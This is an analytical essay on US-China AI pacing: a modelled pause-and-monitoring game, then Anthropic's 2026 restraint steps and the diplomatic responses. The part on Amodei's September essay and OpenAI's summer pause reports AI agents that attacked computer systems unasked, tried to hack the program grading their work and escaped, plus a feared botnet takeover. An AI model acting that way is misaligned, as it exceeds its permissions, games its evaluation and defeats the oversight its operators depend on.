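The threshold looks even lower as a share of computing power. In Gan's fuller model, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed at the same capability. A laboratory normally spends half its compute on improving its models, and quadrupling that compute only doubles the pace. The leader could therefore cut the share from 50% to about 0.86% and stay ahead. At 0.5%, the follower would overtake after about 20 months. These figures assume that the follower's own research is very weak, equivalent to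 what the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute. Chinese laboratories are probably stronger than that, in which case the leader would have to maintain a faster pace.

A leader can also be overtaken and still win. Gan considers a follower that breaks a 36-month mutual pause at the start and passes the leader while the leader waits. The leader still finishes first after restarting, in month 39.6, because the follower has nobody to learn from once it is in front. But a temporary Chinese lead would matter a great deal if Beijing could use it, for example to attack American computer networks.

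### What a pause does to the risk

Gan applies these dynamics to the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The first half of the improvement takes about 15 months and the second half takes three. Three quarters of the risk of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI falls in those last three months.

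The danger depends on how capable the AI is, how fast it is improving, and how much safety research people have done. A year of safety research at the normal 5% of compute cuts the danger at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would have been. During a pause, a laboratory can also use the half of its compute that it was spending on capability for safety research.

The leader can't pause alone for more than 12 months without being overtaken. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. It falls to 29% if the leader pauses for 12 months while the follower races, and to 27% if both pause for 12 months, so a mutual pause of that length is barely safer than a unilateral one. But a mutual pause can last longer, and the risk falls to 7% if it lasts 24 months and to 2.3% if it lasts 36.

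These results assume what Gan calls first-arrival closure, in which the danger from both programmes stops when one country reaches the end of the period, perhaps because that country intervenes to prevent a disaster elsewhere. Under independent closure, each country's AI remains dangerous until that country finishes its own programme. The risk is then 99% if both race and 94% if the leader pauses for a year. Even if both pause for 24 months, it is 79%, because the follower then finishes with much weaker safety research.

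Restraint by the leader alone therefore achieves little under independent closure unless the follower also becomes safer. If the follower's safety research were as productive as the leader's, the leader's 12-month pause would leave a risk of 62%. If the follower kept its weaker programme but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47%. This is a good reason to publish safety research alongside a limit. First-arrival closure also makes it harder for a government to reassure its rival, because a country able to end the danger from a foreign AI programme could probably shut that programme down for other reasons too, which is the advantage Beijing fears.

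The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan starts from a 75% risk for the leader's programme alone, a figure AI Futures Project gave "for the sake of example". The group also suggested that strict regulation might lower the risk to 40%. Gan then set the productivity of safety research so that a simplified 12-month pause would produce exactly that reduction, so the large benefit of pausing comes partly from this assumption. Comparing a short unilateral pause with a short mutual one is more informative, because the result depends less on the overall level of danger.

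### Limits that could raise the risk

Some domestic limits make a leader's own AI safer but raise the total risk if the follower keeps racing. Gan tests two such limits. One is a ceiling on monthly risk, which forces a laboratory to slow down whenever its work becomes too dangerous. The other is a rule that laboratories may do AI research only with models from some months earlier. For the leader alone, the ceiling lowers the risk from 75% to 65%, and the older-model rule lowers it to 68%. If the follower keeps racing, the total risk rises from 80% to 97% under the ceiling and to 87% under the older-model rule.

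Both measures delay the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most capable. This gives the follower, which has done less safety research, time to nearly catch up at a dangerous level of capability, so for a while there are two very dangerous programmes instead of one. The follower's contribution to the total rises from 13 percentage points in an open race to 47 under the ceiling.

A steady limit on compute does better. If laboratories spend 5% of their compute on capability research and 25% on safety throughout, the total risk falls to 41%. Cutting capability research further, to 0.85%, raises the total risk back to 67%, nearly all of it from the follower. Under independent closure, the stricter limit is safer, with a risk of 67% compared with 86% for the milder one. To choose between the two limits, a government would need to know what happens after someone finishes.

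AI Futures Project, which proposed versions of all these limits, prefers to slow down late. It argues that late progress is the most dangerous and that more capable AI systems could help with safety research during the delay. That argument is strongest when the rival slows down too. Gan assumes the follower races at full speed whatever the leader does, but Rendall and colleagues think China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, late delays would do less harm. A wait of 30 to 90 days before new models can be used in research is a milder version of the older-model rule, so a government that adopted one should be ready to drop it if the rival was catching up near the end.

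### Why a mutual pause gets harder to keep

Gan assumes that installed compute keeps doubling every six months during a mutual pause, which makes it 16 times as large after two years. With that extra compute, a follower that secretly resumed work then would catch up in 5.74 months, rather than the 12 months it would have needed at the start, even though the visible gap between the two countries had not changed.

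The leader has to detect the cheating and restart within that time. Gan uses a simple game to examine whether both governments would pay for enough monitoring. In the example, each government gets 2.5 points if both keep to the pause and 1 if both race. A government that cheats without being caught in time gets 3.2, and one that waits while the other races gets 0.6. A government whose cheating is caught in time ends up in an open race and gets 1.

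Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught is about 32%, because its expected payoff (0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2) is then roughly 2.5, the same as the payoff from cooperating. The faster the follower can catch up, the more intensive the monitoring must be to reach 32%. Each government gains 1.5 points from cooperation, so it will pay no more than that for monitoring. At Gan's assumed price, 1.5 points buys enough monitoring to expose a continuing violation after 18 months on average. That much monitoring reaches the 32% threshold only if the follower needs at least 6.89 months to catch up.

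| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Average time to detection needed for deterrence | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1 point)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 31 months | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 27 months | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 22 months | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 19 months | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 15 months | 0.70 | No |

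The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than either government gains from the pause, so neither would agree to continue it.

The least monitoring that deters cheating provides weak security, because a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. By Gan's formula, Washington would need about six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause to hold that figure to 10%, which is more than three times what either side would pay for. The agreement works in the model because both governments calculate their interests in the same way, but a nervous government might want a much lower chance that cheating would succeed.

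### What could extend it

Cooperation would remain worthwhile through month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but an agreement could not begin if it cost twice as much. The power meters, network taps and chip location checks now in development could therefore greatly affect how long a pause lasts, even if none works perfectly.

A quick response also helps. A one-month delay in restarting the leader's research after it detects a violation would move the last workable date from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay would move it to month 10.9. Governments would need to settle in advance who decides that a violation has occurred and who orders the restart.

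The two countries could also commit to matching safety research and check that each side does it. In the model, this cuts the risk during and after a 36-month pause by about a third. In the game, that reduction raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 points to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, both governments will spend more on monitoring, and the pause can last until month 25.5. The benefit disappears if checking the safety work raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

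Slower growth in compute would also help, for instance under a joint ceiling on new data centres. If compute grew faster, doubling every three months, cooperation would end after 10.9 months.

The leader can gain time on its own by guarding its models and research. Halving the rate of diffusion raises the initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are currently so vulnerable to theft that pausing while improving security might even lengthen the lead.

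### How fragile is month 18.9?

The direction of the result is robust, because any follower with growing compute and research of its own will need less time to catch up as a pause goes on. But modest changes to the inputs move the date by many months, and Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on strategic control.

If the leader expected to win 55% of the control at stake in an open race, instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperation and the pause would last only until month 10.8. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but remained six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and an agreement could not start at the assumed price, though it could at half that price. Extending the whole period from 18 months to 36 would move the end of the pause only to month 19.1.

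The game also uses different risks from the rest of the paper: 10% if both pause and 40% if both race, rather than 2.3% and 80%. When Gan uses the paper's other figures, the leader would at first rather tolerate cheating than restart such a dangerous race. The threat to restart becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement works between months 6.1 and 10.4. With a much lower starting risk of 25%, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts only a few days. An agreement works only if both governments fear a race, but not so much that neither would respond to cheating.

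### Testing Plan A

Gan designed the model to test agreements such as Plan A, a scenario AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040. AI Futures Project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, and expects superintelligence in 2030 without such a deal.

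A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's example, but Plan A includes some of the terms that would extend that period. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes joint control over the supply of new chips, shared knowledge of where all existing chips are, and data centres that both sides can audit. Control over chips could slow the growth that shortens the response time, and audits could make monitoring cheaper. AI Futures Project warns that unused compute could cause a very fast takeoff if an agreement collapsed. In response, it proposes that each country be able to destroy the other's computing power.

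*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, argues that the plan is less clear about how the two governments would make decisions together. In Gan's terms, a month of argument after an alarm brings the end of the agreement about four months closer. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the plan's own authors give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening and estimate a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

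### How long should an opening step last?

Each month of a complete halt uses up one month of catch-up time. A 30-day halt would reduce that time from 12 months to 11 in the central case. In a pessimistic case, with a raw lead of four months and half of the follower's progress coming from diffusion, it would fall from 5.5 months to 4.5. The leader would stay ahead in both cases. Postponing one training run would slow the leader much less than a complete halt would.

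The leader might also regain some of its lost lead. In the worked example, a one-month halt shrinks the gap from 100 points to 84. If the leader then returned to its old speed, the follower would advance more slowly than before, because the smaller gap would leave it less to learn from the leader. The leader would recover half of the lost 16 points in about five months. But a follower that relied on its own research would keep everything it had gained.

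A long unanswered halt also uses up the lead that a later agreement would need. At Gan's price for monitoring, both countries can sustain a mutual pause only while the follower needs at least 6.89 months to catch up. A leader that starts 12 months ahead and halts alone for more than about five months would fall below that threshold before the agreement began. If it also needed a month to restart after detecting a violation, it could halt alone for only about four months.

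Slowing down uses up less of a country's lead than stopping. If the American government halved the pace of all its laboratories for six months, the example suggests that China would still need about 9.6 months to catch up afterwards. An offer to slow down for six months is therefore reasonable in the central case, whereas a complete six-month halt would be too long.

The leader also has reason to save most of its available time for later. AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing would be worthwhile once AI can fully automate software engineering, but its members disagree about whether to begin now. Their median forecasts for that milestone fall between 2027 and 2030. In Gan's slower, 36-month version, the leader does best by starting its long pause almost 15 months in. If the leader held back for a month to get an answer from Beijing, it would still have most of its time left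 for a later pause.

An American government could therefore halt a large training run for 30 days, and extend the halt to about three months if Beijing showed signs of responding. If Beijing did not answer, the government could maintain a complete national halt for at most four months. It should shorten these periods if new tests showed a raw lead of near four months, or if Chinese laboratories turned out to depend less on American ideas than Gan assumes.

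## How did rivals respond to the restraint that American AI companies announced in 2026?

A company has come closest so far to doing what the proposal describes. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI was speeding up its own development and announced a step that Anthropic would take alone. The leaders of several competing companies endorsed his call, and the White House soon backed a voluntary accord that included some of the same ideas. China and the United States agreed to hold talks on AI later that month, but Anthropic had asked nothing of China, and its announcement probably had little to do with the talks.

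### From a conditional wish to a first step

Anthropic's June report, *When AI builds itself*, had called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow or temporarily pause frontier AI together, according to Quartz (2026). Leading laboratories in several countries would have to "agree to stop under the same conditions" (Fortune, 2026). The company loosely modeled the idea on treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles but gave few details, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Verdict reported that the company also warned that a pause could be ineffective without countries such as China.

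In June, Anthropic described a pause that it would support if everyone else joined, but it placed no limits on itself. No competitor could have accepted alone, because the condition required several laboratories to stop at once. Osgood wanted one side to act first when each was waiting for the other.

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories could not limit their employers' work, but they showed that many people in the industry wanted a government to make a limit possible. Amodei later named his own goal after the letter.

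In the September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. He thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack into the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He added that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents.

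The disclosure was fairly well chosen. Amodei put much of the emphasis on a failure that any laboratory might have, but also told readers that automated research was working.

Amodei's plan had three steps. In the first, Anthropic would act alone by giving embedded evaluators continuing access, and it called on governments to require other frontier companies to do the same. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei did not insist on this order, but the plan included China only in the third step.

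The first step did not slow anything down. Evaluators can report whether a company is keeping to a limit, but Anthropic had not yet set one. Amodei presented the evaluators as the way to verify later commitments. Arranging for inspection before promising a limit is sensible, but a rival looking for evidence that Anthropic had given something up would have found little.

Anthropic, which had already started working with evaluators, went further in November. In his second essay, Amodei proposed a law that would make companies assess their risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also pace progress at the frontier and limit how fast AI could take over its own improvement. He also announced voluntary steps in the same direction, including the 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to improve the next one. If Anthropic built such a model every six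 months and would otherwise have used it for research immediately, it would have to rely on older models for that work for about 8% of each cycle. Unlike the evaluators, the wait directly slows Anthropic's research, though not by much.

The proposal requires both an act of restraint and a promise of further restraint if rivals follow, and Anthropic never fully combined them. In June, it stated a condition but did not act. In September, it acted but did not say what further limit it would accept if OpenAI or anyone else followed.

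### What the other companies did

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Their support helped politically by making the call harder to dismiss as one company's marketing. But each could endorse a general slowdown while waiting for the others to begin, so the endorsements are weak evidence that any of them would slow down.

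OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer, after its agents escaped. The pause came before Amodei's essay, so it can't have been a response to it. If anything, Amodei was responding to OpenAI, whose incident was one of his two reasons for writing.

The clearest collective action was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, in which six AI companies accepted internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei writes that the accord called for industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Support had become a written commitment within 17 days, but the commitment was voluntary, mostly concerned how companies supervise themselves, and did not oblige them to develop AI more slowly.

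Companies may also have had legal reasons not to go further. Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. A company can limit itself without permission, but it may not be free to agree with a competitor that both will do so.

Amodei expects competitors to follow Anthropic through what he calls a "Race to the Top", which is not a mechanism Osgood had in mind. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, and that the leading company can influence the others most.

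If he is right, a company can get others to match a step without offering anything in return, because staff and customers reward companies that match it. That may work for safety testing, which a company can add without falling far behind. It seems less likely to work for a long delay, because customers might buy a better model from someone else. The argument is also of little use to a government, since Chinese officials would not lose their engineers or customers to the United States for failing to match an American limit.

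Amodei did not rely entirely on this mechanism. He also asked governments to require what Anthropic had volunteered to do. That makes sense within the United States, where the government can pass a law that binds Anthropic's competitors, but no authority can bind both the United States and China in the same way.

### A divided answer in Washington

The administration took up the part of Amodei's plan that companies could carry out voluntarily, but was less receptive to legislation. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". Amodei had proposed rules that would also bind his own company, but such rules can still favour a large firm if it can afford to comply more easily than its competitors.

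The voluntary steps somewhat weaken this charge, because Anthropic accepted evaluators and a 14-day wait before any law required them and gained no legal protection from competition by doing so. A cynic could reply that the wait is a small sacrifice for a law that would hurt other companies more.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became the main public voice for talks with China. In November, he told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries should show how major powers can combine competition with responsible leadership (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Ten days later, he said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

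Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he expected each government to follow its own interests, which would often put the United States in disagreement with China. "We don't work for the global order," he told reporters on 10 November, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while President Xi Jinping called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Trump's objection doesn't necessarily extend to a reciprocal arrangement between the two countries, which would need no global regulator, but he did not present American restraint as something for China to match.

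### How China could read the proposals

The Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party (CCP) newspaper, treated the American proposals as a form of containment. Anthropic's own statements had made this hostile reading easier to support. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, and in November that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In a paper about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and urged them "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up".

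Anthropic's ties to the American government gave Beijing another reason for suspicion. Goldstein, writing for CFR in June, cited a report that the company had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. The Commerce Department also ordered Anthropic that month to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest frontier models. Chinese officials might reasonably have seen the company as an arm of American security policy, or at least a company Washington could command.

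Amodei may sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and that the world would be safer if the United States stayed ahead. There is also a strategic case for combining pacing with export controls, since a leader can slow down for longer without losing its lead if the follower is short of chips. But a Chinese official would see that combination as a request to accept permanent second place.

Xi's public position left some room for cooperation. In Shenzhen, he said China and the United States should strengthen communication and coordination against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). He had also called for human control in Washington. A government could hold that view and still develop AI as quickly as possible, so his statements are not a response to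 a proposal to slow down.

### The September summit and the missing November round

Xi's state visit to Washington began on 23 September, 11 days after Amodei's essay. It produced a plan for talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The essay probably had little influence on this outcome, since governments usually spend longer than 11 days preparing a summit agreement. China's commerce ministry also said the two sides had already held their first AI dialogue during a recent round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At most, the public argument over pacing may have made the agreement easier to announce. Kennedy's speech in 1963 likewise came after the leaders had arranged the Moscow talks.

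The two governments published almost the same text but used different terms for AI. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while Beijing called them an "AI Dialogue", according to the statements quoted by ChinaTechNews. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). AI researchers normally use "super intelligence" for systems far more capable than any human. If Washington warned that "super intelligence" had started to improve itself, a Chinese reader might think the United States had built something much more powerful than it had.

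When asked whether the dialogue with the United States was enough to govern AI globally, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China was willing to continue it but regarded the United Nations as the main channel (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, gives the best public indication of what Beijing hoped to discuss next. People involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time was short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The commentary suggests starting with a shared scale of AI risks, because the governments had not agreed what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. It calls for rules on which incidents a country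 must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to report. It also asks for more countries to have a voice.

These terms for a hotline are more demanding than those either government had announced. They also suggest that some people close to the Chinese side took loss of control over AI seriously as a practical problem. Some people in Beijing might therefore be receptive to an American offer that began with evidence about escaped agents, even though the commentary proposes no limit on development.

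Bessent's expectations only partly overlapped with this agenda. He wanted prompt warnings of serious incidents, checks on advanced systems before release, and human authority over consequential decisions. China's public summary did not list the last two, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As of 17 November, the governments had not said who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

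It is unclear whether the dialogue met again in November. On 10 November, Rubio said that each side had heard the other's perspective in exchanges "at a technical level", but that there was nothing to announce. A week later, no date had been made public, and on 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month. The White House had promised an exchange "by November", while the wording in the Chinese text was "in November", so American officials could perhaps say the technical exchanges had fulfilled the promise.

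### Shenzhen and the new chip rule

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be allowed to conduct major military actions autonomously. He called this one of the major achievements of the trip. Xinhua's report does not mention such an agreement, though it includes Xi's general remark about human control. Xinhua also reports that Trump named "super intelligence" among areas where the two countries should cooperate more, along with farm products and energy.

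The military agreement limits how governments use AI, not how quickly they develop it. It would also be hard to verify, because a foreign government cannot easily see whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a computer's recommendation. Still, it may help reassure each side about the other's intentions.

Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department announced new restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the meeting. Bessent said the next day that remote access "has been curtailed". The leaders showed warmth in public, but their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace,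 fragile truce* (2026) expected the new restrictions to test the improvement in relations.

The US government already restricted sales of the same chips to China, so it may have thought the rule merely closed a loophole. The Chinese government had more reason to notice the rule than Anthropic's voluntary steps, because the rule had the force of law and directly affected Chinese laboratories. Anthropic's evaluators and 14-day wait made no visible difference to those laboratories.

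### How Osgood would have scored it

The table compares Anthropic's conduct with Osgood's main rules. It treats American competitors and China separately because Anthropic's message to the competitors was much clearer.

| Osgood's rule | Toward American competitors | Toward China |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the step and its purpose | Yes | Public, but combined with a promise to keep the American lead |
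| Invite a response in some form | Partly: asked governments to require the same step | No |
| Carry out the step without waiting | Yes: evaluators had started by November | Yes, but China had no way to check |
| Keep the ability to resist | Yes | Yes, with export controls in place |
| Use several fields | Slightly: evaluators, then a wait | No |
| Persist without a full answer | Yes: further steps in November | No offer to persist with |
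| Take larger steps as the rival responds | Steps grew, but not in return for anything | No |

Anthropic followed GRIT fairly well in its dealings with competitors. It kept its promise without waiting for anyone, then took further steps two months later. It departed from GRIT mainly by asking for a law that would impose an identical measure on them, instead of inviting each company to respond in its own way. Google DeepMind, for example, might have preferred to delay a model.

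Anthropic hardly attempted GRIT with China. It did not tell Chinese laboratories or their government what would count as a response, or what they would get in return. China's failure to match Anthropic's step is therefore not evidence that it would reject a clear offer. The September agreement cannot count as a success for GRIT either, because the governments reached it through their own negotiations.

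### What would change if a government made the offer

A president could offer China things that Amodei could not, because the American government can bind every laboratory in its territory, admit foreign inspectors, ease a chip restriction, or postpone a new one while it waits for China's answer. A Chinese official who received an offer from Anthropic would have had to ask whether OpenAI would follow and whether Washington approved.

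A government would also avoid some of the suspicion that Anthropic faced, because it has no shares to sell and gains no commercial advantage from regulating its own companies. But it would face more suspicion about strategy because, unlike Anthropic, it decides on export controls. If it announced a 30-day limit in the same week as another chip rule, Beijing would probably treat the limit as a distraction. Washington would not have to lift its existing controls to avoid this problem, but it could at least add no new ones while its offer was open.

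In the autumn, company leaders supported slowing down in principle, and more than a thousand employees wanted the government to help. This support should make a binding limit somewhat easier to introduce in the United States, although the companies might become less supportive once it delayed one of their models. The administration's preference for voluntary measures and its insistence on keeping the lead look like bigger obstacles than industry opposition.

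A government would also have a way to reach Beijing that did not exist before September. The wider dialogue suits the warning better than the incident channel, since AI acceleration builds up over months and may involve no accident that anyone would report. Kyle Chan, cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation in the dialogue might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though distrust could hinder even that. American officials could use the dialogue to show their Chinese counterparts the evidence of acceleration and the terms of a first limit before announcing either. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, an early chance to discuss such an offer in person.

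## Should the offer come with pressure, and what if the rival does not answer?

A government that limits its own AI work has to decide whether to threaten its rival at the same time, and how long to wait for a reply. Some analysts would start with restraint, and others with economic pressure. Still others would not slow down at all, and would rely on stronger defences or cooperation over safety. Washington probably doesn't need to add a threat, because resuming work on a date it has already announced would limit what Beijing gains from ignoring the offer.

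### Restraint first

Osgood argued that one side has to go first because otherwise each will keep waiting for the other. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argued that diplomacy over AI requires mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust. It also warned that important groups might not engage with pacing until one of the governments treated it as at least possible. A government would show this more clearly by adopting a binding limit than by making a speech.

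China's foreign ministry first reacted to the idea of pacing by dismissing Amodei's September essay as "fearmongering", according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a Carnegie Endowment interview (Leicht and Singer, 2026). Singer thinks this reaction probably reflected geopolitics rather than a permanent position, and that it may change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If he is right, a refusal this winter would be weak evidence of how Beijing would respond a year later.

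Critics of going first think China would exploit American caution. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* describes the argument that the United States can risk being careful only if it has an enforceable, verifiable treaty or finds ways to "degrade, deter, disrupt" China's ability to build AI. This is a strong argument against making caution routine, but it is weaker against a single 60-day step, which has a known downside and doesn't depend on a treaty that might take years.

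### Pressure first

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not agree to a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to restrict trade until China accepts a mutual deal.

The payoffs used earlier show why this might work. Beijing got 4 points for matching American restraint, and 5 for racing alone if it expected a decisive advantage, so it would race even if it fully trusted Washington. Suppose throttling cost Beijing 2 points whenever it raced against a restrained United States. Racing alone would then be worth only 3, and Beijing would match if it were more than two thirds sure that Washington was sincere.

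But Beijing would give the penalty less weight if it doubted that Washington would impose it. If it thought the chance was below 50%, the expected penalty would be under 1 point, and Beijing would still gain more by racing than by matching a partner it trusted completely.

Beijing has some reason for doubt. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025, the Trump administration was holding back new export controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting a trade truce. Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium* attributes the truce to "mutually assured supply chain disruption", in which each country can cut off goods the other needs. China has also been adding to its means of retaliation. The White House said in October 2025 that Beijing would effectively end its export controls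 on rare earths, metals that many electronics require. Six months later, Chu (2026), in *Under cover of trade truce with Trump, China expands economic pressure toolkit*, reported that Beijing had instead moved quickly to acquire new tools.

Throttling would also hurt Americans. McFaul's *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (2026) estimates that a sharp or complete break with the Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. A partial restriction would cost less, but it would endanger agreements that the administration values. In September, the two governments extended the truce by two months from 10 November (The National's *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026)). The White House said China would buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028 (Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new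 AI safety* (2026)). On 20 November, Trump said he was negotiating a "very comprehensive deal" with Beijing (The News International's *Trump says only older US chips should go to China* (2026)).

The November chip rule, however, is evidence that Washington can apply some pressure without ending talks. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, calls the rule the biggest move on technology controls of Trump's second term. The administration announced it days before Trump was due to meet Xi, and the meeting went ahead, although neither leader was asking the other to slow down AI.

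Chip controls differ from trade throttling because they slow China directly, whatever Beijing decides. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would double the American advantage in computing power in 2027, from six times what Chinese firms have to 12 times. The effect by 2030 is much less certain, and the advantage could be anywhere from five to 17 times, depending mostly on how many chips China learns to make. If Washington instead let Chinese firms rent computing power through American companies, the advantage would peak at seven times in 2027 and fall to between three and five by 2030.

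A larger advantage would let the United States hold back for longer, which is why Amodei wants both pacing and controls. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, gives the opposite advice. She wants safety talks kept separate from the rest of the economic contest, partly because Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, had warned that such talks could become another attempt at containment.

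### Does a threat spoil the gesture?

Osgood's rule about retaliation covers a rival that exploits a concession, not one that merely fails to respond. China would be ignoring the American offer if it carried on with its AI programme as before, but exploiting it if it accelerated to overtake an idle United States.

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished threats from warnings, and the essay *Coercive Cooperation* applies his distinction to AI. A threat promises a punishment that the sender might prefer not to carry out when the time comes. A warning describes what the sender would do in that situation anyway. "We will resume work on 1 March if you have not responded" is a warning, and Beijing would easily believe it because the United States would want to resume. "We will cut trade if you have not responded" is a threat, and Beijing would have to guess whether Washington would accept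 the damage to itself.

A threat can also make the opening step look less sincere. In the earlier example, the step raised Beijing's trust to 82%. Suppose a sincere government would add a trade threat 30% of the time, and an insincere one, which wants to slow Beijing down by any means, 90% of the time. Beijing's trust would then fall to about 60%. Beijing would need two thirds even after the penalty made racing less attractive, so the threat would fail. If sincere governments made trade threats as readily as insincere ones, trust would stay at 82% and the threat would succeed. These figures are invented.

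*Coercive Cooperation* favours a gentler kind of pressure. It proposes pressing the other side toward mutual security, mainly by making the dangers of an arms race plain and by avoiding visible confrontation. In its payoffs, each side gets 95 points from mutual security, while the winner of a contest for domination gets 100 and the loser gets −100. A state that was certain of its rival's cooperation would still gain 5 points by seeking domination, so information alone might not be enough. A penalty of slightly more than 5 points would be enough, which supports modest pressure if the essay is right that winning adds so little.

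The safest combination is probably to leave existing controls in place, add none while the offer is open, and announce when American work will resume. Washington could still impose trade measures later if China clearly exploited the limit, and it would then have a better argument to make to its allies.

### Resilience instead of a slowdown

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The essay responds to "mutual assured AI malfunction", a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang under which states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Mazarr thinks this threat is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also thinks it is destabilising, because nobody would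 know when to attack.

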